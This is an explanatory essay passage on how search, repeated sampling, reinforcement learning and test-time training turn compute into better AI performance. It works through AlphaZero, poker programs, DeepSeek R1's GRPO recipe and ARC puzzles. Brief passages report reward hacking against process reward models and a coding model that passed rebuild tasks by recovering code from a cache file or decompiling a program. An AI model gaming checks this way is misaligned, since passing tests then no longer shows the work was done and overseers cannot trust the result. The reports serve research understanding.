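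AlphaZero examined about a thousandth as many positions as Stockfish but used more than a thousandth of the compute, because it evaluated each position by running a large neural network on four specialized chips. Training used another 5,000 chips to generate games and 64 to adjust the network, and AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours. *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* reports that in later matches AlphaZero stayed ahead with one-tenth of Stockfish's thinking time but fell behind with one-thirtieth. The two programs ran on different hardware, so these matches did not compare them on a fixed compute budget.

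Stockfish adopted learned knowledge in a form that needed less computation. In August 2020 its developers added an efficiently updatable neural network, or NNUE, to evaluate positions, and kept the alpha-beta search. A typical move changes only a few of the network's inputs, so the program recalculates only part of the evaluation, which makes it fast enough to run on an ordinary processor. The developers trained the network on evaluations that a program had produced by searching millions of positions to moderate depth. The network's evaluation therefore captures some of what the program previously needed a search to find.

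According to Copeland's *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement*, the new version of Stockfish searched about half as many positions per second. It was still about 90 Elo points stronger in the tests the team published in *Introducing NNUE evaluation*, including one of 60,000 games. In 2023 the developers deleted the hand-written evaluation, about a quarter of the program's code. They wrote in *Remove classical evaluation* that it was "probably the best of its class" but no longer mattered for the engine's strength.

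Berliner's group was therefore right that a program should give up some speed to evaluate each position better. The knowledge camp was wrong about where the knowledge to do this would come from. The evidence on that point mostly favors Sutton, but Stockfish still uses many search rules that people designed for chess, and the version that beat Fruit with a thousandth of the compute had no neural network.

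### Who gets the credit for 1997?

Deep Blue needed its special hardware given the software IBM had. But Hippke's revised estimate is that a home computer from the same year would have been about good enough if it had run Stockfish 8. The value of extra compute depends on the software that uses it, so there is no single figure for hardware's share of the credit.

IBM's chips allowed it to beat Kasparov in 1997, about nine years before ordinary programs on ordinary PCs reached his level, around 2006. IBM could not have saved the money by waiting for a better idea, because Stockfish 8 came from many small improvements, which its developers tested by having computers play enormous numbers of games.

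## How do tree search and repeated sampling turn compute into better answers?

AlphaZero beat Stockfish while examining about a thousandth as many positions. It chose them with Monte Carlo tree search instead of the alpha-beta search used by earlier chess programs. Developers of language models later tried to adapt Monte Carlo tree search, with mixed results. They had more success with the cruder method of sampling many answers and picking one, at least where a computer could check the answers.

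### Monte Carlo tree search

AlphaZero's neural network takes a position and produces two outputs: a probability for each legal move, called the prior, and a value, which is the result it expects from the game. The search uses both to build a tree of positions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides each pass through the tree, called a simulation, into four phases:

1. Selection: starting from the current position, the program follows the highest-scoring move at each step until it reaches a position it has not evaluated.
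2. Expansion: it adds that position to the tree.
3. Evaluation: the network estimates the position's value and the priors for the moves that lead on from it.
4. Backup: the program goes back along the path, adding one to each move's visit count and updating its average value.

The score used in selection comes from a formula called PUCT. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, give it for AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's predecessor:

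score(a) = Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + N(a))

- Q(a) is the average value the search has found after move a.
- P(a) is the network's prior for the move.
- N(a) is the number of times the search has tried the move, and N is the total for all moves from that position.
- c is a constant that sets how much the program explores.

Suppose c is 1 and there are two legal moves, with priors of 0.7 and 0.3. After 100 simulations, the first move has 80 visits and an average value of 0.10, and the second has 20 visits and an average of 0.05. Their scores are 0.186 and 0.193, so the program tries the second move next, even though its average is lower. If two more visits leave that average unchanged, the second move's score drops below the first's and the program switches back.

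When the search ends, AlphaZero plays the move with the most visits. During training, the visit counts also serve as the target for the network. In the example, the network began with probabilities of 70 and 30 percent, and the search divided its visits 80 to 20, so training moves the network toward 80 and 20. Silver and colleagues trained AlphaZero to minimize this loss:

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) · log p(a) + a penalty on large weights

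Here z is the result of the game, v is the value the network predicted, π(a) is the share of search visits to move a, and p(a) is the network's prior. AlphaZero ran 800 simulations for every move in 44 million games of chess against itself. As the network's predictions got closer to the search results, later searches started from better priors and values and produced better targets.

Chess programs that used Monte Carlo tree search had previously been much weaker than alpha-beta programs. Silver and colleagues suggest that Monte Carlo tree search suits a neural network because it averages evaluations over many positions, so the network's errors tend to cancel out, while alpha-beta can base its move on the single worst error. According to *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), this type of tree search converges on the minimax value in two-player games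 where one side's gain is the other's loss, so the two methods should agree given unlimited compute. The advantage of Monte Carlo tree search is that it gets a good answer from relatively few evaluations.

### What search was worth in Go and Hex

In Go, AlphaGo Zero's network had a rating of 3,055 when it played the move with the highest prior probability, and the same network reached 5,185 with five seconds of search per move. The version of AlphaGo that defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016 was rated 3,739, so without search the new network would have been weaker than its predecessor. The higher rating used much more compute, because search ran the network thousands of times per move instead of once.

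Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much extra training it would take to replace search. He used Hex, a game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board that can be any size. He trained about 200 networks with AlphaZero's method on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, then had saved versions of them play one another. Over the range where performance was improving, ten times the training compute added about 500 rating points. A player with twice its opponent's compute won about two-thirds of the time.

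Jones then varied the size of the search from 1 position to 512. On the 9×9 board, each tenfold increase in training compute could replace about a 15-fold increase in test-time compute, until the search was down to a single position.

This exchange rate gives a rough rule for dividing compute between training and search. Let T be the compute already used for training and S the compute for all the games the program will play. Training ten times as much uses an extra 9T and saves 14/15 of S, so it reduces total compute when S is more than about 9.6 times T. The more games a program will play, the stronger the case for training it more rather than searching more in each game.

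Jones was surprised that training compute and test-time compute could so easily be exchanged. He had expected the same improvement to take much less compute at test time. His explanation is that search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play in all of them. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes that other researchers found similar returns to training compute in Connect Four and Pentago, but the 15-to-10 rate comes from one small game.

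### Poker

The largest estimate of how much search helps comes from poker. Noam Brown, now a researcher at OpenAI, built poker programs as a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University. Research groups entered their programs in an annual competition that allowed only two processor cores and a few seconds per hand, so they focused on larger models and longer training. A model's size depended on how many "buckets" it used to sort similar hands. Brown recalls in the No Priors podcast episode *The bot Cicero can collaborate, scheme and build trust with humans* that his group went from 5,000 buckets to 30,000 and then 90,000.

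In 2015, Carnegie Mellon's poker program lost an 80,000-hand match against four professionals. It had trained for about two months on 1,000 processors, but it acted instantly during play, while the humans stopped to think about difficult hands. Noam Brown, one of its developers, then calculated that adding search during play would help as much as making the model and its training 100,000 times larger. In three years, he had made them about 100 times larger. He spent the next year on search, and in January 2017 the new program, Libratus, beat four top professionals decisively.

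Searching in poker required a new method, because a player can't analyze a hand in isolation when the opponent's cards are hidden. Brown and Sandholm (2017), in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, use a coin toss to illustrate the problem. Player 1 sees how the coin lands and can sell it or play on. Selling earns player 1 50 cents if the coin is heads and costs 50 cents if it is tails. If player 1 plays on, player 2 guesses the side, and the loser pays a dollar. Player 2 should guess heads 25 percent of the time. If the two selling prices are swapped, player 2 should guess heads 75 percent of the time, even though the guessing game is the same. The poker program Libratus therefore started from a rough strategy for the whole game and refined the part it had reached, making sure the refinement fit the rest.

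The 100,000-fold figure is approximate, since Noam Brown gave it from memory. It compares search with more training but doesn't count the compute used by the search itself. His lecture slides, *RL for LLMs*, show the comparison for a medium-sized poker game, so the factor may be different for the full game.

Brown has used poker to support both sides of the argument about methods and compute. His lecture ends with Sutton's claim that search and learning scale arbitrarily. But his later program for six-player poker looked only a few moves ahead instead of searching to the end of the game, and it cost less than $150 to train. On the podcast he called it "an algorithm breakthrough" that would have been possible 20 years earlier if anyone had known how.

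### Sampling many answers

The simplest way to spend test-time compute on a language model is to ask it the same question many times. Language models choose tokens partly at random, so the answers vary. If each answer is right with probability p, independently of the others, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, and k answers are all wrong with probability (1 − p)^k. The probability that at least one is right is therefore:

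pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 0.02, the chance of getting at least one correct answer is 2 percent with one sample, 18 percent with ten and 87 percent with 100. A model that nearly always fails on a single attempt can therefore usually produce a correct answer if it is sampled enough times.

Scores on real benchmarks improve more slowly because some questions are much harder than others. If p is 0.04 on half the questions and zero on the rest, the average is still 0.02, but 100 samples solve only 49 percent. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Bradley Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) found a much larger gap between the formula's prediction and actual results. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, solved 0.02 percent of a set of competitive programming problems with one sample each and 7.1 percent with 10,000. If every problem had been equally hard, the formula would have predicted 86 percent.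 The Pythia models, which had probably seen less code in training, solved none of these problems even with 10,000 samples.

The researchers define coverage as the share of problems for which at least one sampled answer is right. To estimate it for k samples, they drew many samples per problem, counted the right ones, and calculated the chance that a random set of k would include at least one right answer.

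On SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of real software bugs, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9 percent of the bugs with one attempt at each and 56 percent with 250. The best system at the time fixed 43 percent with one attempt. However, the benchmark's own tests identified the successful attempts, and a programmer with a new bug might have to write such tests first.

### Picking the right answer

Without a test, a system can take a majority vote and return the most common answer. According to Noam Brown's slides, this raised Minerva's score on MATH, a set of competition-style problems, from 33.6 to 50.3 percent, but the score stopped improving before 100 samples. Voting converges on whatever answer the model gives most often. If the right answer comes up 20 percent of the time and a particular wrong answer 30 percent, more samples make the wrong answer more likely to win. Liu adds in notes on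 Brown's lecture, *Appendix B. Guest Lecture*, that samples from the same model often share the same mistake.

Bradley Brown and colleagues measured the gap between generating a correct answer and selecting it. On MATH, raising the number of samples per problem from 100 to 10,000 increased the coverage of Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the share of problems with at least one correct sample, from 82.9 to 98.4 percent. The share of problems where the system selected a correct answer rose only from 40.5 to 41.4 percent, even with the best result from voting or a model trained to score answers.

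In best-of-N sampling, a verifier scores each of N answers and the system returns the highest-scoring one. This works best when checking is much easier than solving. In The Transcript Desk's *A Single Number Doesn’t Make Sense Anymore*, Francois Chaubard, interviewing Noam Brown, doubts that a system trained only on bubble sort, a slow way to sort a list, would ever arrive at the faster merge sort. Brown replies that if it did stumble on merge sort, the gain in speed would be easy to verify.

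Even a fairly accurate verifier can lose most of the gain from repeated sampling. Suppose p is 0.02 and the verifier accepts every right answer and a fraction f of the wrong ones. If the system picks at random from the accepted answers, its chance of being right can't exceed p / (p + f(1 − p)), however many samples it draws.

| Samples | f = 0 | f = 1% | f = 5% | f = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
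| 10 | 18% | 18% | 15% | 12% |
| 100 | 87% | 64% | 29% | 17% |
| 1,000 | nearly 100% | 67% | 29% | 17% |

When wrong answers outnumber right ones 49 to 1, a verifier that accepts 5 percent of the wrong ones lets through about two and a half of them for each right answer. The verifier has to be more accurate when right answers are rarer, which is a problem because rare right answers are the main reason to draw so many samples.

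Verifiers can fail this way even in programming. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of colored grids and applies it to a new grid. A system can write programs and keep those that reproduce the examples, but these programs may still get the new grid wrong. According to *State of the art*, a competitor's research notes, one search method found a correct answer to 30 percent of the puzzles within 250 attempts but scored only 19 percent when it had to submit two answers.

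### Why one long chain of thought replaced the tree

The Chinese company DeepSeek tried to apply AlphaZero's method to language while developing R1, the reasoning model it released in January 2025. The company planned to find good answers by tree search, train both the language model and a value model on them, and repeat. Its report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), lists this among the company's unsuccessful attempts and gives two reasons.

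The first is the size of the search space. A chess player has about 35 legal moves per turn, while a language model picks each token from a vocabulary of around 100,000, and an answer can run to thousands of tokens. This is less of an obstacle than it sounds, because the model gives nearly all of those tokens a negligible probability, much as AlphaZero's priors rule out most moves.

The second, more serious reason is that DeepSeek found it hard to train a good value model. The value model guides every step of the search, so its mistakes affect the whole answer, and it is difficult to tell whether a half-finished argument is going well. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) explains that without a good value model, DeepSeek's language model could not keep improving itself through search. AlphaZero had depended on this cycle of improvement.

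DeepSeek had similar trouble with process reward models, which score each step of an answer. Steps in general reasoning were hard to define and hard to check for correctness. Training against such a model also led to reward hacking, in which the language model learns to get high scores without reasoning better. DeepSeek found that process reward models helped rank finished answers, but not enough to justify their extra compute in large-scale training.

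R1 instead writes one long chain of thought, in which it can try an approach, notice a mistake and go back, which is much of what a tree search does. It needs no separate value model to decide when to backtrack, and each attempt can draw on earlier ones, unlike independent samples. But long chains are slow because the model has to write its tokens in order. A chain that is ten times longer takes about ten times as long, even if idle chips could be working on other attempts.

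### Where search has come back

DeepSeek's failure was one company's experience with general reasoning, and explicit search has since worked better in tasks that provide feedback along the way. *State of the art* describes several examples from 2025. AB-MCTS, a version of Monte Carlo tree search, treats whole answers as the nodes of its tree. At each step, it uses feedback, such as the results of running code, to choose whether to "go wider" by generating a new answer or "go deeper" by revising an old one.

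AlphaEvolve has a language model write programs, scores them on a measure such as running time, and shows the model the earlier programs and their scores so it can write better ones. Its predecessor, FunSearch, drew millions of samples from small models. AlphaEvolve uses much stronger models and needs only thousands of samples. This difference resembles Jones's trade between training and test-time compute.

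Some systems have also revived AlphaZero's cycle of searching and then learning from the results. SOAR, which solved 52 percent of the public test set for an ARC benchmark, trains on its failed attempts as well as its successes. A program that gives the wrong output for one puzzle correctly solves a different puzzle, the one its outputs define, so SOAR can use it as a training example. *DeepSearch* (2025) puts a tree search inside reinforcement learning. Each node is a reasoning step instead of a single token, and the search chooses which node to extend by comparing unfinished branches across the whole tree.

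Developers have also returned to parallel work because chains of thought have become long. According to Noam Brown's 2026 slides, OpenAI's o1 worked for seconds, o3 for minutes, and the company's model that reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad for hours. Systems that run models inside additional software now work for days or weeks. Waiting for one chain that long becomes a bottleneck, so developers divide the work among several agents. Brown notes that parallel methods such as voting and best-of-N save time but use compute less efficiently than a single chain.

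### Same compute, more compute

Whether repeated sampling from a smaller model beats using a larger one at the same test-time compute depends on the task. Bradley Brown and colleagues compared two Llama 3 models given equal compute. The 8-billion-parameter model, which could make more attempts, had higher coverage than the 70-billion-parameter model on school math, competition math and formal proofs. The school and competition math results assume a perfect verifier. On competitive programming, the larger model was almost always better. Sampling also fixed more bugs for less money on SWE-bench Lite, where five attempts per bug with the DeepSeek model fixed 29.6 percent for $10.80 in total, while one attempt with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 26.7 percent for $51.

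The choice of search procedure matters too. In its developers' experiments on coding and engineering tasks, AB-MCTS consistently beat both repeated sampling and standard Monte Carlo tree search. It counts as a new method under the fixed-budget test because it gets better results from the same model by choosing better where to use the next call.

Spending more compute on the same procedure also brings regular returns. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) reanalyzed Jones's results for a Hex network whose training was fixed while the size of the test-time search varied. A curve fitted to part of the data accurately predicted the rest. For language models, Bradley Brown and colleagues found that coverage c after k samples often follows c ≈ exp(a·k^b), although the fit is looser than for training. A curve of this form through the SWE-bench Lite results at 1 and 250 samples gives coverage of about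 16 percent for one sample, 32 for ten, 50 for 100 and 65 for 1,000. Each tenfold increase in samples therefore adds around 16 points, so more compute can fix more bugs when good tests are available. For math problems where the system can only choose an answer by vote, the gains stop before 100 samples.

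## How does reinforcement learning on long chains of thought work, and what in it was new?

Reinforcement learning uses a model's sampled answers to change the probabilities of its future answers, whereas repeated sampling alone leaves the model unchanged. OpenAI showed in September 2024 that this training could make a model much better at math, and DeepSeek published a detailed method four months later.

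### One problem, eight answers

DeepSeek's algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which the company introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Suppose the question is how many positive divisors 360 has. The right answer is 24, and training on the question takes four steps:

1. The model writes eight answers, each with its own chain of thought.
2. A program compares each final number with 24 and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. Say two answers are right.
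3. The program calculates each answer's advantage, which measures how much better or worse it did than the group.
4. The program adjusts the model's weights so that the tokens in the two right answers become a little more likely and those in the six wrong answers a little less likely.

The advantage of answer i is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation:

A(i) = (reward(i) − mean) / standard deviation

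Here the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.433. Each right answer has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. The numbers change with the difficulty of the question:

| Right answers out of 8 | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
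| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |

A right answer has the most effect on training when few others in its group are right. If all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from the group. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses a variant of GRPO called DAPO, which discards such groups.

The fourth step is crude because a right answer may include a mistake that the model later corrects, and training makes the mistake more likely along with the correction. The method still works because useful steps appear more often in right answers than in wrong ones, and the difference builds up over many questions.

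In full, GRPO adjusts the model to maximize this quantity:

J = average over the group of min(r · A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A) − β · D

- r is the probability of an answer under the adjusted model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it.
- A is the answer's advantage.
- clip keeps r between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, which limits how far one batch of answers can move the model.
- D measures how far the model has drifted from a reference copy, and β sets the penalty for drifting.

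If ε is 0.2, a right answer in the example contributes 1.73 · r until r reaches 1.2, and making the answer more likely than that adds nothing. DeepSeek used a much looser limit, an ε of 10, in R1's first reinforcement learning stage because a tight limit can cut off the learning signal from many tokens.

The older standard algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), needs a second model, usually about as large as the one being trained, to predict the final reward from a partly written answer. This prediction is hard when the model writing the answer may later reject what it has written, and the difficulty resembles the problem that made DeepSeek's tree search fail. GRPO avoids it by comparing finished answers with one another.

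### What OpenAI showed with o1

OpenAI announced o1 on September 12, 2024, with two charts of its accuracy on the AIME, one against training compute and the other against test-time compute. Accuracy rises fairly smoothly on both charts, which use a logarithmic scale for compute, so each doubling of compute brought a roughly similar gain. OpenAI did not disclose how much compute o1's reinforcement learning used.

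OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12 percent of the problems on the 2024 AIME. OpenAI reported that o1 solved 74 percent with a single answer per problem, 83 percent with a majority vote among 64 answers, and 93 percent when a learned scoring function chose among 1,000. Sampling many answers still helped, but much less than the move from GPT-4o to o1.

According to OpenAI, o1 learned to correct its mistakes, break difficult steps into simpler ones and try another approach when one failed. *o1 a technical primer* describes this as implicit search. Human raters strongly preferred an early version of o1 to GPT-4o for data analysis, coding and math, but not for some writing and other language tasks.

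### R1-Zero

OpenAI hid o1's raw chains of thought from users and published no algorithm, so the best evidence about the method comes from DeepSeek. In its simplest experiment, R1-Zero, DeepSeek started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, and applied the reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO without first fine-tuning the model on worked solutions. The prompt asked only for reasoning followed by an answer. The model earned rewards for correct answers and for putting its reasoning and answer in the required format. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of the training problems because they were too hard to check.

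Each step of R1-Zero's training used 32 questions, with 16 answers to each. Over 10,400 steps, the model generated about 5.3 million answers, and its AIME score rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Majority voting raised the final score to 86.7 percent.

R1-Zero's answers also grew much longer, although DeepSeek did not reward length. Longer chains of thought left room for checking and backtracking, which led to more right answers, so training reinforced the longer chains. Words such as "mistake," "verify" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" was almost absent early in training and became common after step 8,000.

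Some of the growth in reasoning that *DeepSeek-R1* presents as "self-evolution" came from a decision by DeepSeek's engineers to let the model use more compute. At step 8,200, they doubled the maximum length of an answer from 32,768 tokens to 65,536, and both accuracy and average length jumped.

The base model may also have seen this style of reasoning before. DeepSeek found that its pretraining data included web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models. To test whether this mattered, it applied the same training to Qwen2-Math-7B, a model released before o1. The trained model scored 22.3 percent on the AIME, compared with 7.9 percent for the ordinary chat version. Copying o1 can't explain that gain, but the test doesn't show whether the training added ability or brought out ability the model already had.

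### Did R1 just write more?

DeepSeek also compared its finished model, R1, with GPT-4o on 366 problems from 2024 math competitions. R1 solved 61.8 percent and used an average of 8,793 tokens per problem for its reasoning. GPT-4o solved 24.7 percent and used an average of 711 tokens. Voting among 16 GPT-4o answers per problem used more tokens than R1 did but barely improved GPT-4o's score.

This is close to a fixed-budget test, and it favors the view that R1 used a new method. The comparison is imperfect because the models came from different companies and a token from one may need more compute than a token from the other. Still, it shows that extra tokens alone are not enough. R1 also used more tokens on harder problems, from fewer than 7,000 on simple competition problems to more than 18,000 on the hardest.

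### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero was hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese in a single chain of thought. To fix this, DeepSeek trained R1 in four stages:

1. It fine-tuned the base model on thousands of readable examples. Most began as R1-Zero's own correct answers, which people and another model then rewrote.
2. It applied reinforcement learning for reasoning, with an extra reward for staying in one language.
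3. It sampled new answers, kept the correct ones, and fine-tuned the model on about 600,000 of them plus 200,000 examples of writing and other tasks.
4. It applied reinforcement learning again, this time also rewarding helpfulness and harmlessness.

The first stage made the model more pleasant to use and its reasoning more human-looking, but lowered its AIME score to 59.0 percent, compared with R1-Zero's 77.9. DeepSeek blamed the drop on the small number of examples. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 74.0, and the final model reached 79.8. The language reward also made the reasoning look more human, but slightly reduced performance.

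DeepSeek reported that this work took 147,000 GPU-hours, which would cost $294,000 at a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. R1-Zero accounted for 101,000 of those hours. The total excludes the base model's training and the preliminary experiments on a smaller model.

Other models could then learn from R1 with far less compute through distillation, in which a small model trains on a larger one's answers. DeepSeek fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on the 800,000 examples from the third stage, and it scored 72.6 percent on the AIME. The same base model scored 47.0 percent after more than 10,000 steps of its own reinforcement learning. Even a distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 28.9 percent, about three times GPT-4o's score in DeepSeek's tests. Smaller models could thus learn, by imitation, good chains of thought that had taken a large model and a lot of sampling to find.

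### Which ingredients were new?

Most of the ingredients were older than o1. The policy gradient, which raises the probability of rewarded actions, goes back to a 1992 paper by Ronald Williams, which *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) cites. Checkable rewards had already been used in games, where AlphaZero learned from wins and losses. Chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user gets better answers by asking for intermediate steps, dates from 2022.

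STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), a 2022 method, had already combined several of these ideas. A model wrote out reasoning for problems with known answers, and its developers kept the reasoning that led to correct answers, trained the model on it and repeated the process. In the example with eight answers, STaR would train only on the two right ones, while GRPO also learns from the six wrong ones. The third stage of R1's training is much like a round of STaR.

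| Ingredient | Date | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Policy gradients | 1992 | Old |
| Checkable rewards | By 2017 in games, 2022 in STaR | Old |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | 2022 | Known for two years |
| Training on self-generated reasoning | 2022 | Known for two years |
| Group-normalized advantages | February 2024 | New, but mainly a way to save compute |
| A strong base model | December 2024 for DeepSeek-V3 | Largely a product of pretraining scale |
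| Stable training on very long answers | 2024 to 2025 | Engineering |

GRPO probably wasn't decisive. In February 2024, DeepSeek used it on a 7-billion-parameter model, and the score on the MATH benchmark rose from 46.8 to 51.7 percent. Less than a year later, R1-Zero gained 62 points on the AIME with the same algorithm. The benchmarks differ, but so did the size of the base model, the permitted length of answers and the amount of training. In his lecture slides, Noam Brown describes R1-Zero simply as "GRPO scaled up." Once DeepSeek had tuned one setting, PPO came close to GRPO on MATH.

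The base model mattered because reinforcement learning needs some right answers to reinforce. If a model solves a problem 15.6 percent of the time, a group of 16 answers has a 93 percent chance of including at least one right one. If it solves the problem once in 10,000 attempts, the chance is 0.16 percent, and nearly all the compute is wasted. DeepSeek's early experiments with 7-billion- and 16-billion-parameter models brought no meaningful gains on the AIME. Qwen2-Math-7B, a model specialized in math, did improve, so size can't be the whole explanation. Rush also reports in *A technical report on Composer 2* that lowering a coding model's pretraining loss improved its later performance in reinforcement learning.

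Training on long answers required engineering work. DeepSeek had to keep chips busy while a few very long answers finished. It also replaced the reference copy of the model every 400 steps, so that the penalty for drifting from that copy would not limit the model's progress. And it avoided PPO's usual per-token penalty, which adds up over an answer and can discourage long ones.

The main new finding was empirical. Rewarding only the final answer could keep improving a model for thousands of training steps, if the base model was strong enough and had enough room to write out its reasoning. The combination was new, though most of its parts were already known, and it gave developers a reason to increase the compute used for reinforcement learning as well as for pretraining.

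### Beyond math problems

DeepSeek could score math and competitive programming with simple rules, but not essays. For general requests, R1's training used reward models that had learned to predict which answers people would prefer. In one experiment, this preference reward kept rising while the model being trained got worse at programming contests. DeepSeek therefore used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps.

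More recent systems often break a judgment into smaller parts. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) trains models to plan trips using up to 60 calls to outside tools. A language model converts each finished plan into structured data, and the system then scores the plan on common sense and on whether it meets the traveler's requirements. Each group has eight attempts, as in the divisor example.

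*DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) trains agents that research a question and write a report. A grader scores each report against a rubric, a list of criteria based on collected evidence. After 140 training steps, the agent matched the average score that an earlier system, DR Tulu, had reached after 1,900. The whole project cost about $1,700, compared with more than $30,000 for DR Tulu. Better feedback can replace a lot of compute. But after about one pass through the 9,000 training questions, further training didn't help and sometimes made the model worse. Doubling the number of questions allowed it to improve again, so the supply of questions, not compute, had been the limit.

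Software agents need whole environments to practice in. In January 2025, DeepSeek had done little reinforcement learning on software engineering because the tests took too long to run. R1 fixed only 49.2 percent of the bugs in a standard benchmark, while its non-reasoning counterpart fixed 42.0 percent. Developers have since put much more work into such tasks. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) describes a system for generating many agent tasks. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* explains how the maker of a coding tool now called Grok Build creates them from real code. An agent deletes a feature from a program, the model in training has to rebuild it, and the program's tests supply the reward. Composer 2.5 trained on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as its predecessor.

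Some of these tasks had unintended solutions. In one case, the model recovered part of the deleted code from a leftover cache file. In another, it decompiled a program to reconstruct a missing interface. The tests passed, so the model earned the reward without doing the intended work.

Attempts at these tasks can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, so a single final reward gives little information about what went wrong. If the model calls a nonexistent tool once among hundreds of successful calls, the mistake hardly affects its score. Cursor's engineers address this by inserting a short hint at the point of the error, recording how the hint changes the model's token probabilities, and training the model to reproduce those changes without the hint. This adds something new to the R1 recipe, because GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage.

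### How much compute goes into this stage?

Early reasoning models used little compute for reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's 147,000 GPU-hours are about 5 percent of the 2.788 million that *DeepResearchEval* (2026), quoting the V3 paper, reports for DeepSeek-V3. In 2025, the research organization Epoch AI estimated the share at about 20 percent for R1, less than 1 percent for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra, and less than 0.01 percent for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning. The last two models had first trained on examples written by other reasoning models, so their figures leave out much of the compute used to develop their reasoning ability.

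Amodei wrote in January 2025 that every company was still spending little on the reinforcement learning stage, and that raising spending from $100,000 to $1 million was enough for huge gains. OpenAI trained o3 with ten times as much compute as o1, and Epoch AI thinks this almost certainly refers to compute for reasoning training. Epoch AI calculated that if tenfold increases continued every few months, reasoning training would catch up with the largest training runs within about a year. After that, it could grow only as fast as total training compute. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* claims that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all used GPT-4o's base model, which would mean that OpenAI's gains over 18 months came from post-training alone.

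Composer 2.5 has the highest disclosed share of compute among recent models. Cursor built it from Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. According to Cursor's *Composer* page, 85 percent of the model's total compute went into Cursor's additional training and reinforcement learning. That figure includes further pretraining on code, so the share for reinforcement learning alone is lower.

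*MiMo-V2.6* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning cost $2.6 million for the larger of two models and $0.9 million for the smaller. As spending rose, the larger model's score on a software engineering benchmark increased from 58.4 to 72.6 percent, and the smaller one's from 48.7 to 65.7 percent. For the larger model, 43.8 percent of the money went to generating attempts, 43.5 percent to updating the weights and 12.7 percent to grading. In *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, Wilhelm (2026) argues that developers should always report this breakdown, because the same total can buy a larger model, more attempts, more updates or better grading.

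The best share of compute for reinforcement learning need not be the same for every model. In chess experiments, Shen and colleagues found that it rose from 5 to 32 percent as the budget for a 20-million-parameter model grew. Extra pretraining helped more until the model was strong enough to learn from its own attempts. In the simplified mathematical model in *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026), the best share also rises at first but later falls, and pretraining always receives the most compute. Neither result comes from a large language model, so they are weak evidence about whether a share as high as Composer 2.5's is best for a much larger budget.

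## What does training on the test problem itself add?

Reinforcement learning changes a model's weights before release, and every user gets the same weights. Test-time training changes the weights after a problem arrives, using data made from that problem. *MELD* (2026) notes that this weight change also distinguishes test-time training from ordinary test-time scaling, which uses more compute on a question but doesn't change the weights.

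Many of the experiments use ARC-AGI-1, the 2019 predecessor of the ARC-AGI-2 grid puzzles. A puzzle typically has about three example pairs of input and output grids, called demonstrations. The solver then gets two guesses at the output for a new input, and a guess is correct only if every cell is right.

### One puzzle, five steps

Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, applied the technique to language models. Suppose a puzzle has three demonstrations, and each output keeps the largest shape from the input and erases the rest. The system has to work out this rule:

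1. It hides the output of one demonstration and treats that demonstration as a question, with the other two as examples. Doing this for each demonstration makes three practice puzzles with known answers, and swapping the order of the examples makes six.
2. It makes more practice puzzles by rotating, flipping and recoloring all the grids in a puzzle in the same way. The largest shape is still the largest, so the answers are still known. The system uses up to 250 practice puzzles.
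3. It trains the model on them for two passes.
4. It answers several rotated and flipped versions of the real question, reverses each transformation, and submits the two most common answers.
5. It discards the changes to the model and starts the next puzzle from the original weights.

The third step is practical because it trains only a low-rank update, known as LoRA. The model replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA (up to a constant factor), where B and A are thin matrices. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it contains 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 128, B is 4,096 by 128 and A is 128 by 4,096, so training adjusts only about 1 million numbers.

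Akyürek and colleagues tested each part of the method on 80 puzzles with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model:

| Version | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| No test-time training | 5 |
| Full method | 29 |
| Full method, scoring only the hidden output in training | 26 |
| Full method, with one update shared by all puzzles | 22 |
| Full method, with single input-output pairs as training examples | 18 |
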